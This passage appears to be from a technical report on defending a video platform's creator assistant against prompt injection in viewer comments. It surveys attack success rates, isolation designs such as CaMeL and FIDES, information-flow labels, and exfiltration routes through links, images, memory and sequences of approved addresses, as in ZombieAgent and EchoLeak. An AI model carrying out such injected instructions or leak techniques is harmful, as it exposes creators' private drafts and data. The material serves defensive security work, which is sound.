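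Anthropic's models have improved as well. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks in coding, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result until then on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. However, coding tests may understate a model's vulnerability in other settings. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February tests of Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

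Both companies have since released newer models, so the figures above may understate how robust the best current models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card the same month. None of the figures is for Google's Gemini models, which probably run Ask Studio.

A free feature for millions of creators may not use the best model. OpenAI's cheaper models did worse against indirect injections. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of them and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report. Luna therefore failed 20 times as often as Astra. A platform that switched from Astra to Luna to save money would weaken its defence even if its security code stayed the same.

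### How small chances add up

As with FlowSeal, a low failure rate gives less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%. An attempt here is a hostile comment that the model reads, so comments that retrieval never selects don't count. The table applies the same formula to OpenAI's figures for its strongest and weakest GPT-6 models, assuming hostile comments would succeed as often as the attacks in OpenAI's tests.

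| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2% | 34% | 88% |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.20% (GPT-6 Luna) | 35% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A successful injection isn't yet a leak, which also needs private data in the context and an exit.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may ignore an instruction in a comment once and follow it the next time. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* reports a 2023 test in which ChatGPT was asked several times to summarize the same video and followed an instruction hidden in the transcript only once or twice. Each new summary a creator requests likewise gives a hostile comment another chance to work.

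Real attempts aren't independent, however. In Anthropic's February figures for Opus 4.6, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

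Suppose, as an extreme case, that a particular comment always works on one channel in 100, because of how that channel's assistant is set up, and never works on the rest. The average success rate is 1%. Posting the comment 200 times on one randomly chosen channel still has only a 1% chance of success, but posting it once on each of 200 randomly chosen channels has an 87% chance of working at least once. When repeated attempts on the same channel tend to fail together, a single creator is therefore much better protected than the platform is against an attacker who will target any creator.

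The expected number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If one comment reaches the assistants of 10,000 channels and the average success rate is 0.21%, the attacker can expect 21 successes.

The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success because it assumes that attempts are independent. It gives the 200th attempt the same chance as the first, but an attacker who learns from failures improves with practice, as happened in the adaptive attacks.

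Rate limits reduce *n*. If an account can post only five comments on a channel, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the total chance falls from 87% to about 5%. An attacker with 40 accounts can still make 200 attempts. Allowing comments only from accounts that have been subscribed for a minimum time makes those accounts slower to prepare, which discourages casual attackers and mass posting across many channels. The limit also has to cover edits, or an attacker could put a new attack in the same comment every day.

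These measures don't limit how much an attacker can practice attacks on their own channel. The platform could cap how many summaries a new channel may request and look for channels whose own comments keep triggering the injection classifier. Few honest creators' channels would show that pattern, so it would be a useful early warning.

### What these measures are good for

There are good, though limited, reasons to use delimiters. They add only a few words of input and take an afternoon to set up, and the platform benefits from better training whenever it moves to a more robust model. Creators keep every feature, including the assistant's ability to compare complaints about the last video with the draft of the next one. Girrens and Wang's stricter checks, by comparison, stopped many legitimate tasks.

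Telling the model that comments are not instructions also helps against comments that distort a summary or add a false notice to it, because a model that recognises a comment as data might not follow it. Keeping drafts in a separate context would not prevent this kind of tampering.

Relying on these defences alone is risky because the attacker chooses the input. A test result is an average over the attacks tested, but an attacker needs only one that works and can keep looking for it. Failure rates have fallen quickly and may fall further with the next generation of models, but a low measured rate doesn't limit how often a better attack could succeed. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that such testing can break a defence but can't prove that it is robust.

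*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, with security rules enforced outside the model. The conjecture is unproven, though a long record of broken defences supports it. The recommendation makes sense even if the conjecture is false, because a platform can't promise creators that the model will keep their drafts safe unless someone can show that it will ignore every hostile comment.

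Shim and colleagues raised a similar objection to privacy rules that the model itself enforces: "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". Adding a second model as a classifier doesn't fully solve this problem, because the attacker writes the text that both models read. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several guardrails combined.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still treats robustness as useful, because a model that resists most attacks reduces the burden on the other defences. For example, if ordinary code blocks outside links, that block is needed less often when the model is robust, and a creator's draft is less likely to leak through a route the designers overlooked. Classifiers also record who is attacking and how, which is useful if somebody reads the record.

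A sensible version of Ask Studio's comment summaries would mark comments as untrusted tool results, use a model trained against adaptive attacks, and run the classifier each time the assistant reads a comment, because the commenter may have edited it since the last check. The draft should stay out of that model call unless the assistant needs it to answer the creator's question.

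## Splitting the work so that no model sees both

A creator-facing assistant can use both comments and drafts without putting them in the same context. It splits the creator's request across several model calls, and ordinary code controls what passes from one call to the next. A hostile comment may still mislead the model that reads it, but that model cannot see the drafts or send anything out.

### Willison's two-model pattern

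Willison proposed this kind of split in 2023. As Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) describe it in *Language-Based Agent Control*, a *privileged model* plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a *quarantined model* reads it but has no tools. The privileged model receives only a name for whatever the quarantined model produces, and code fills in the contents when a tool needs them.

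Suppose a creator asks the assistant to summarise this week's comments and save the summary in a notes file. The privileged model requests the comments, and the code stores them as $comments. The quarantined model summarises them, and the code stores its text as $summary. The privileged model then requests a tool call to save $summary to the file. Its context contains only the creator's request and the two variable names. If a comment contains an instruction to email the latest draft to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email.

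The pattern restricts tools, so a platform that wants to protect drafts must also keep private data out of the quarantined model's context. Even then, the pattern protects the choice of actions better than their contents. The summary may include a link or an instruction from a hostile comment, and another model may later read the notes file. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that pays an invoice as its user intended, but the invoice contains the attacker's account number.

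The pattern also rules out some tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. Summarising comments and saving the result is data independent, but adding a job to the editor's list if viewers are complaining about the sound is not, because the privileged model would need information from the comments to select the right action.

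### CaMeL

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues extended the pattern in a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted text arrives, and a special interpreter runs it. A comment can't add a step because the steps are already set when the quarantined model reads the comment.

CaMeL also deals with the invoice problem. According to Girrens and Wang, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record against a separate policy for each tool. A payment policy can require that the account number come from the user. Protection therefore depends on somebody writing a correct policy for every tool.

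It also depends on accurate records. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a leak that CaMeL's interpreter misses. In their example, a program handles a customer's secret bank balance and two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, which both start as true:

1. If the balance is above a threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false.
2. If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false.
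3. If *rich* is still true, it emails a stranger.

The stranger gets an email only if the balance is high. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it. If the balance is high, the program never changes *rich*, so CaMeL still treats *rich* as public in the third step, and the email goes out. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

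Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. When a check blocks a program, ordinary Python code starts a new attempt, and CaMeL doesn't track information through that code. Whether a check blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts could reveal all of it. A commenter would struggle to exploit either leak, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the comments.

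### FIDES step by step

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a *planner*, a model that requests a tool, gets the result and then chooses the next action. Because the planner doesn't have to write a whole program first, FIDES can handle tasks whose steps depend on data, such as a creator's request, "If viewers are complaining about the sound, add a job to the editor's list."

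1. **Label the messages.** The developer's instructions and the creator's request start out as trusted and public. The context's label is the join of the labels of all the messages in it.
2. **Hide what would raise the label.** The planner requests the comments. Each field of the result has its own label, and code moves a field into a variable if its label is not at or below the context's label. The planner can see when each comment arrived, because the platform's servers record that, but in place of the text it sees a name such as #comments_0.text.
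3. **Query the quarantined model.** The planner asks whether the text in that variable complains about the sound and requires a yes-or-no answer. *Constrained decoding* enforces the format: as the quarantined model writes, the software allows only tokens that lead to a valid answer. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled as untrusted and as a yes-or-no value.
4. **Reveal the answer.** The planner asks to see the new variable. The word "yes" enters its context, which is now untrusted, but only to the extent of one yes-or-no answer.
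5. **Check before acting.** The planner requests the tool that adds the job. Code compares the labels with the tool's policy and runs the tool only if they pass. A cautious policy would refuse, while a more practical one would accept, because strangers could influence only a yes or a no. If the code refuses, it tells the planner, which can try something else.

A label can record the format of an answer. Yes-or-no answers rank lowest, followed by choices from a list and then free text. A policy can therefore accept a short, fixed answer from an untrusted source but reject a paragraph from the same source.

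Values in variables also keep their own labels when a tool uses them. A policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. The assistant can then send the editor a summary of comments without the comments affecting who receives it.

FIDES would need two changes before it could protect drafts. It labels the user's messages as public by default, which would be wrong for a message with a draft attached. It also normally checks only tool calls, treating the final answer to the user as harmless. The comment that extracted a title from Ask Studio used a link in such an answer, so the platform has to check answers too.

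### How much work the systems can still do

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat in Slack. They treated a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner that read everything, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With suitable policies switched on, no attacks succeeded against either.

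The researchers reached those figures by correcting AgentDojo's count, which included attempts that the checks had blocked. They also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer, so the result doesn't show that FIDES prevents false summaries.

The checks alone stopped the attacks, but hiding data in variables lets more legitimate tasks pass them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50.0% of tasks on average across the four settings, about 8 percentage points more than the basic planner under the same checks. With o1, an early reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. Without the checks, FIDES completed 6.3 points fewer tasks than the basic planner with o1 and 23.7 points fewer with GPT-4o, which sometimes confused variable names. Both models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

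With GPT-4o, FIDES with its checks on completed 50.0% of tasks, compared with 84.3% for an unprotected planner. This is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES. Some of the tasks it failed to complete were ones the policies were meant to prevent, such as reading a file and making whatever payment it specified.

The test is also less informative about drafts than about hostile text, because the researchers hid data from the planner only when it was untrusted, not when it was private. They relied on the checks to stop private data from leaving. They also left out fixed-format answers because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

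Two teams have since run CaMeL with newer models, and both found that its checks blocked a large share of legitimate work. Garby and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks three times each with two models, and Zhou and colleagues ran 21 Slack tasks with four models. Each team compared CaMeL with its own system.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, also writes a program in advance, but it first practises on simulated data, where errors are harmless and nobody can plant an attack. The program can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task in which the user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file. When the team removed the option to trust outside data, that attack no longer worked, but completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

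Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, lets a model that reads untrusted text keep its tools, and checks each use of them against everything the model has read so far. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks on, but took about three times as long.

| System | Tasks | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, GPT-4o | All four AgentDojo settings | 84.3% | 41.9% |
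| FIDES, GPT-4o | All four AgentDojo settings | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| CaMeL, two models | Banking | 32–34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Randori, three models | Banking | Not tested | 31–36 of 48 |
| CaMeL, four models | Slack | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |
| ELBA, four models | Slack | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 |

Models now resist AgentDojo's attacks too easily for the benchmark to show how much protection the checks add. In Zhou and colleagues' Slack tests, every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the checks off. The team therefore changed ELBA so that models carried out any attack they received. Without checks, between 16% and 42% of attacks then succeeded, depending on the model. With checks, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded. This result should give a platform more confidence than a low failure rate would, because the checks protected the data even when models obeyed every attack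 they received.

### Comparing a draft with what viewers ask for

The hardest requests for a creator-facing assistant are those like "Does my draft answer what viewers ask for?", because the answer depends on both the comments and the draft. The comments and the draft can still stay in separate contexts if a fixed list of topics connects them.

| Step | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
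| Quarantined model | The comments and a list of 500 topics | The numbers of the 20 most requested topics |
| Ordinary code | The 20 numbers | The names of those topics, in the order of the original list |
| Draft model | The creator's question, the draft and the 20 names | An answer for the creator |

For the phone reviewer, the list might include "battery life", "video in low light" and "repair costs". The quarantined model returns numbers such as 17, 204 and 388. The code confirms that the model returned exactly 20 different numbers between 1 and 500, sorts them and looks up their names. The draft model can then report that the draft covers battery life in its fourth minute but never mentions repairs. The draft model has no tools, and its answer appears only on the creator's screen.

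The quarantined model can't reveal the draft, because it never receives it. Strangers can still influence the draft model through the choice of topics, and that influence has a limit. If a format allows *N* different outputs, one output can carry at most log₂ *N* bits. There are 500! / (20! × 480!) ways to choose 20 topics from 500 when the order doesn't matter, so the limit is

log₂ (500! / (20! × 480!)) ≈ 118 bits.

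The table compares this with other formats. For free text, it assumes 1,200 characters, each a letter or a space.

| Output of the quarantined model | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
| 20 of 500 topics, sorted by code | 118 bits |
| 20 of 500 topics, in an order that the model chooses | 179 bits |
| 20 sorted topics, each with one of three moods and one of five sizes | 196 bits |
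| A 200-word summary | About 5,700 bits |

Sorting the topics removes 61 bits that a model could otherwise use to encode a message in their order. If creators want the most popular topic first, the code can rank the topics itself by counting comments.

A low limit on bits isn't enough to make a format safe. In principle, 118 bits could encode about 25 letters, enough for a short command. The list gives stronger protection because the draft model reads only names from it, and none of the 500 names is an instruction. A 200-word summary could contain a complete instruction to add a link containing the draft's title, much like the comment that worked on Ask Studio.

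People the platform trusts therefore have to write the list. If a model compiled it from comments, an attacker could try to get an instruction accepted as a topic name. The creator could add topics for the channel but shouldn't include the name of an unreleased product, because the quarantined model reads the whole list.

This design departs slightly from the strict separation principle because strangers have some influence on a context that holds a draft. Under the label rules, the draft model's answer is private to the creator and open to influence by anyone. The creator may read it, but it can't trigger an action unless the policy makes an exception.

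A fixed list loses detail. A viewer's question about whether the phone's video stays sharp while walking at night counts only as another vote for "video in low light". Including moods and sizes recovers some of the detail and uses another 78 bits. Ordinary code can also show the creator the original comments next to the answer, without passing them through the draft model.

The result can also be wrong. A hostile comment might cause the quarantined model to report that viewers want the creator to cover a certain company's product, and the creator might then change the draft. The platform can limit this by classifying each comment in a separate model call, having code add up the results, and counting each account once. Each comment can then add at most one vote, even if it manipulates the model. This takes more calls and doesn't stop someone with many accounts, but that person could also mislead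 a creator who reads the comments without AI.

The simpler alternative is to give the comments and the draft to one model without tools and show its answer only to the creator. This keeps all the detail, and FIDES would allow it. But a commenter could dictate part of the answer while the draft was in the same context, so the draft's safety would depend entirely on how the app displays the answer. With the topic list, a commenter who finds a way to leak data that the designers missed can't tell the draft model to use it.

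### When labels spread

A system that combines labels cautiously tends to become more restrictive as it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this *label explosion*. An answer gets the restrictions of everything in its context, so every answer late in a long conversation may be labeled both private to the creator and open to influence by anyone. The assistant can then only display text.

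In Costa and colleagues' test, turning on the checks cut the basic planner's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack, because one untrusted item restricted everything that followed. Hiding such items in variables reduced the loss, but FIDES, a planner that does this, still fell from 63.8% to 47.6% in Slack. In one task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner fetched a list of channels anyway, which made the rest of the conversation untrusted.

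Researchers are looking for more precise labels. In 2024, Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a method that finds the messages a response seems to depend on and generates the response again from those alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages, since the model didn't read anything else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an answer carries about each source, or removing a source to see whether the model's action changes, but it describes the problem as open.

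A video platform can avoid much of the problem by starting each request in a new context with only the data that request needs. A comment summary on Monday then doesn't restrict draft feedback on Tuesday. General office assistants can't do this as easily, because their users expect one conversation to cover email, files and the calendar.

A system sometimes has to treat untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved a limit on the damage this can do in their system. Trusting a value there changes only the record of who may have influenced it, not who may read it, so trusting a value by mistake can't make a draft public. It can still permit a harmful action, as in the two payments that got past Randori.

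Knowing who sent something isn't enough to justify an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a verified signature proves where a document came from but not that it is safe to follow. For example, a comment from a trusted channel moderator's account may quote a stranger's comment in full.

### What the choice of action reveals

FIDES doesn't stop implicit flows, in which an assistant's choice of action reveals a secret. Suppose the reviewer's assistant reads the draft about the unannounced phone and then pins a viewer's question about that phone to the top of the comments. The pin request contains nothing from the draft, but viewers who see the pinned question may guess what is coming.

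The property that FIDES guarantees is *explicit secrecy*. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of all the data, identical except for their secrets, and let *g* be the combined effect of the actions that the assistant took. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

where =ₗ means "has the same public data". In other words, the same actions must have the same public effects whatever the secret is. The definition never asks whether a different secret would have led to different actions, so it permits the pinned comment. Noninterference would forbid it, because changing the draft would change what the public sees.

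Costa and colleagues point out that, in practice, noninterference would ban public actions after the assistant had read anything secret. That would severely limit an office assistant, which has to read private email to answer it. But a tool that gives feedback on drafts would lose very little, since it doesn't need to pin, post or hide anything. The platform can withhold public actions from any context that contains a draft and handle publishing in a new one.

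Garby and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for assistants that do need to act. They designed a small programming language called the LLMbda calculus. Its programs can call a model, copy a conversation for a side task and discard the copy, or clear a conversation and start again. Developers can use these operations to build the two-model pattern by having a model read comments in a cleared copy of the conversation. The language labels every value and conversation, and tracks whether the program reached its current step because of a secret. If it did, the program can't add a message to a public conversation.

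Models choose words partly at random, so the guarantee has to compare probabilities. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of everything an observer might see under two different drafts. To get the distance Δ between them, take the difference in probability for each thing the observer might see, add up the sizes of these differences and halve the total. The chance that the program never finishes is div. The team proved a property that implies

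Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If the program always finishes, each outcome has the same probability under both drafts, so the observer learns nothing. If it fails to finish 2% of the time with one draft and 4% with the other, Δ is at most 0.03, and the probability of any one outcome can differ by at most 4 percentage points. A run that a check blocks counts as unfinished, so blocked runs can leak a little. A platform should therefore avoid repeating them automatically, because CaMeL's retries could reveal a whole secret that way.

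The team checked the proofs by computer, and the proofs cover the actual program that calls the model rather than a simplified description of it. The guarantee still depends on developers labelling each source correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. The only published test of the approach's practicality so far is the one on banking tasks.

### Saved conversations and memory

Separate contexts give little protection if a memory feature later joins them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's saved memories. From then on, the app sent all the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image. Instructions in a comment that got into a creator's saved memories could likewise take effect when the creator later opened a draft.

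Girrens and Wang designed SPA for this problem. For each result, it stores the value, its label and a short description. The planner writes the description before any tool runs, recording the result's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. When a new request arrives, the planner reads only the descriptions. If it needs an earlier result, it adds a step to its plan to retrieve the value, which returns with its old label. The planner runs once per request and can't revise the plan after the tools have run, so text in a stored comment never reaches it.

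To test this, the researchers turned AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests and put any attack at the start of the conversation. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reads stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
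| Planner reads descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% is about two runs, and AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans, so the true rate may be zero. But few attacks succeeded even when the planner could read everything in memory, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed attacks. Their results are therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of protecting memory than of how well SPA protects it.

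Hiding the stored values reduced the completion rate by only 3.4 points, while the label checks reduced it by another 27 points. The planner could usually find what it needed from the descriptions. When an earlier request had saved the right result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without the checks and 89.9% with them. A platform could therefore hide stored comments from its planner with little drop in the completion rate, even if it found the checks too restrictive.

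The descriptions must not contain strangers' text. Chat software often has a model write a title for each saved conversation, and after a comment summary that title may repeat a commenter's words. If the assistant loads the list of titles while a draft is open, those words and the draft are in the same context again. Software can avoid this by using code to build each title from the date and the type of request. When a creator wants to use last week's comment summary while working on a draft, the assistant can retrieve the 20 topic numbers without loading the summary's text.

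## Controlling links, replies and other ways out

To answer some questions, the assistant needs the comments and the draft in the same context. A creator might ask whether a joke in the new script would annoy the viewers who complained about the last one, and a list of topic numbers can't convey the tone of those complaints. But once the assistant reads both, a stranger can write a comment that influences what it says about the draft. The draft then stays private only if ordinary code controls every way the assistant could send it out, including links and replies.

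### The exits of a creator's assistant

| Exit | Who may receive the data | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clickable link | Whoever runs the linked website | When the creator clicks, or when an app fetches a preview |
| Image in an answer | Whoever hosts the image | As soon as the answer appears |
| Web request by a tool | Whoever runs the website the tool contacts | While the model is still working |
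| Suggested public reply | Everyone | When the creator publishes it |
| New title or thumbnail | Everyone | When the change takes effect |
| Message to a third party | The recipient, and anyone they forward it to | When the assistant sends it |

Data can leak even through messages that only the user reads. Microsoft let its agent Copilot Cowork email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could display external images, and Willison (2026) reports that loading the images could send data to an attacker. The security company PromptArmor describes a similar problem with assistants that people use through Slack or Telegram. These apps can fetch a preview of any link in a message, so a link can leak data without anyone clicking it. If a platform also sends its assistant's answers by email or phone notification, it has to check the links again for each of those routes.

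An assistant's tools need their own controls, in addition to those on its answers. Google had already restricted links and images in Gemini's answers when Tenable got the assistant to put a user's saved information into a request made by its browsing tool. Even looking up a website's name can leak data, because the name can contain a secret and the attacker can run the server that answers the lookup. In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), Willison describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allowed several network commands without asking the user, including commands an attacker could use to leak data this way.

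### Checking the answer before it appears

By default, FIDES checks labels only before tool calls, so it would have missed the link in the Ask Studio answer. Costa and colleagues note that it can instead check every action the planner takes, including its final reply. That check would have stopped the leak if the leaked title was private. Code would separate the answer into text and links and work out who would receive each. The text reaches only the creator's screen, so it would pass the confidentiality rule. A link's address also reaches whoever runs the website, so the link would fail, and the app would display the text without it.

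If the context held only public titles, the confidentiality rule would allow the link, and the creator would still see a false notice linking to the stranger's website. The platform would need the action rule to block the link.

The check works only if the code finds every link that the app will display, including links in unusual formats like the one in EchoLeak. In a safer design, the model fills in separate fields for text and video numbers, and the app displays the text without interpreting any formatting. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies a similar standard to tools. A field counts as harmless only if the developer can show that the receiving software won't act on it, which excludes any field that could trigger formatting code, a bot or another agent.

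### Links and images, from the strongest control to the weakest

**Plain text only.** An answer without working links or images can't send anything to an outside server by itself. After Tenable showed that a stranger could plant a phishing link in Gemini's summaries of technical logs, Google switched that feature to plain text. The creator can still copy an address into a browser, and some apps automatically turn anything that looks like an address into a link, so developers have to switch that off. Comment summaries lose little as plain text because they rarely need links to outside websites.

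**Links that code builds from a fixed list.** The assistant may need to point the creator to a video or a settings page. The model can return an item's number, and code can look up the address. The model then has no way to write a title into the address, but its choice of link can still carry information. If the list has *n* links and an attacker can see which ones someone opens, and in what order, then *k* openings can reveal up to

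*k* × log₂ *n* bits.

With 1,024 permitted links, one click can reveal up to 10 bits, enough to identify the unannounced phone in the creator's draft from a list of 1,024 possible names. If a tool opens links by itself, five openings can reveal up to 50 bits. That limit falls to about 43 bits if the tool opens each link at most once and the attacker can't tell the order.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* used this method against ChatGPT. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses, so the attack supplied a set of ready-made addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT could then spell out private data by opening them in sequence, without changing any address. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in December. In 2026 Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. According to Willison, Anthropic then stopped Claude's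 page-reading tool from following links in the pages it fetched.

All of this depends on the attacker seeing which link someone opens. Outsiders can't see visits to the creator's own Studio pages, so a list limited to those pages is safer than one that includes other people's videos. The owner of an obscure video might notice a single new view.

**Lists of approved websites.** A platform can instead allow any address on a website it trusts, but EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got past such lists. Willison reports in *The Summer of Johann* that ChatGPT's list once included a Microsoft cloud domain where any customer can rent storage and read the access logs. Tenable (2025) found that ChatGPT always allowed links on bing.com, including those that forward people from Bing's search results to other websites. An attacker with a website in Bing's index could therefore receive data through an approved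 address.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company now checks the exact address rather than the website. A separate program, which has no access to anyone's conversations, records addresses that appear on the public web. If an address was already public, it probably doesn't contain one user's secret, so ChatGPT may load it automatically. This stops a model from leaking a draft's title by writing it into a new address, but the model could still leak information through its choice of which public addresses to load. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. It adds that a large website may already have enough indexed pages to spell out a message, and suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

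**Warnings.** When OpenAI can't match an address to its index, ChatGPT either looks for another website or shows the user the address with a warning that it may include information from the conversation. This is the weakest of the four controls because it relies on the creator to notice a problem, and an attacker can have the model encode a title so that nobody would recognise it. A blanket ban would also block useful links, such as the example in OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* of a car-search link that includes the user's city. A creator's assistant has less need for such links, so a platform can usually choose one of the stronger controls.

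### Suggested replies

A suggested reply is a model's answer to a stranger's comment, and the creator can publish it with one tap. The model that drafts it should read only public material, such as the comment, the published video and the creator's earlier replies. If a viewer asks when Episode 7 comes out, the model can repeat "this winter" from the public description. It can't reveal the date in the private production note because it never received the note.

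A label check cannot replace this separation. If the model had read the production note, only the creator would be allowed to read its replies, even a simple "thank you". The check would block every reply unless the creator authorised it as a release of private data. If the model's context contains only public data, the creator can focus on tone and accuracy when approving replies. A creator who wants to announce the date can type it in.

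Automatic thumbnails need a similar limit. The system can choose among images the creator has approved for publication, so that changing the thumbnail reveals little more than which image performed best. It shouldn't take new frames from private footage or write new text on an image after reading a draft.

### Keeping strangers out of the decision to release

Creators sometimes want an assistant to release something private. In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition for such releases called *robust declassification*. Under this condition, a system may release secrets, but an attacker who can influence the system must learn no more than one who only watches it.

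Let *O*(*s*, *a*) be everything outsiders can see when the secret is *s* and the strangers' input is *a*. The condition requires that, for any two secrets and any two inputs,

if *O*(*s*₁, *a*) = *O*(*s*₂, *a*), then *O*(*s*₁, *a*′) = *O*(*s*₂, *a*′).

Suppose the draft's title is either "The Quarry" or "The Harbour". If the creator asks the assistant to summarise ordinary comments, outsiders can't tell which title the draft has. If a hostile comment leads the assistant to put the title into a link and the creator clicks it, outsiders can tell, and the condition fails. The condition holds if the creator publishes the title on purpose, because outsiders then learn it whatever the comments contain.

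The condition covers both whether to release something and what to release. A creator might ask the assistant to announce the date of Episode 7 and answer the most common questions. If a comment leads the assistant to add the title, the creator has authorised the announcement, but a stranger has chosen part of its contents. To prevent this, code can lock the list of private facts for the announcement before the assistant reads any comments.

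*Enforcing Robust Declassification*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, showed how to prove the property for conventional programs by analysing their code before it runs. The method doesn't apply directly to a language model, but developers can keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that authorises releases. *Trident* (2026) uses one model to plan, one to read untrusted data, and one to write the rules on what the system may do. The third model works only from what the user asks for. It doesn't receive the planner's requests for approval, because a hostile email might have shaped them.

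*Causality Laundering* (2026) suggests limiting each permission to particular values, and argues that whatever authorises a release must sit outside the model and resist manipulation. FlowSeal, which asks a second model to judge outgoing messages, falls short of this condition because the attacker can influence the message being judged. Santos-Grueiro uses ordinary code to authorise releases. The code passes one checked value to one destination, such as a date to the date field of an announcement, and doesn't treat the word "approved" in a stranger's text as approval.

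A channel's potential attackers include more than anonymous commenters. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, extends the condition to systems whose users don't all trust one another. For example, a sponsor may help write the description of a sponsored video, but the sponsor's text shouldn't affect whether the assistant reveals the channel's revenue.

### What the person approving must see

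When no rule can settle a case, the usual solution is to ask a person for approval, but people get used to approving. Costa and colleagues call this "confirmation fatigue", and OpenAI gives it as a reason not to warn about every unfamiliar website.

A platform should save its requests for approval for unusual releases, because a creator who has to confirm every reply and every link will probably stop reading the requests. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. People heeded some kinds of warning, clicking through fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing in both browsers. But they clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with a third of Firefox's. One possible reason is that Firefox could save a user's exception, while Chrome repeated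 the warning.

The request also has to contain enough information for a decision. A useful one shows:

- the exact text or image that would leave, with any encoded part of a link decoded where possible;
- who would receive it, such as "everyone" or a particular email address;
- which private source it draws on;
- whether text from strangers was in the context.

Code should write the description of the assistant's request, because a hostile comment that shaped the request could shape the assistant's own summary of it too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a mechanism that follows part of this advice. When ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, OpenAI's software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

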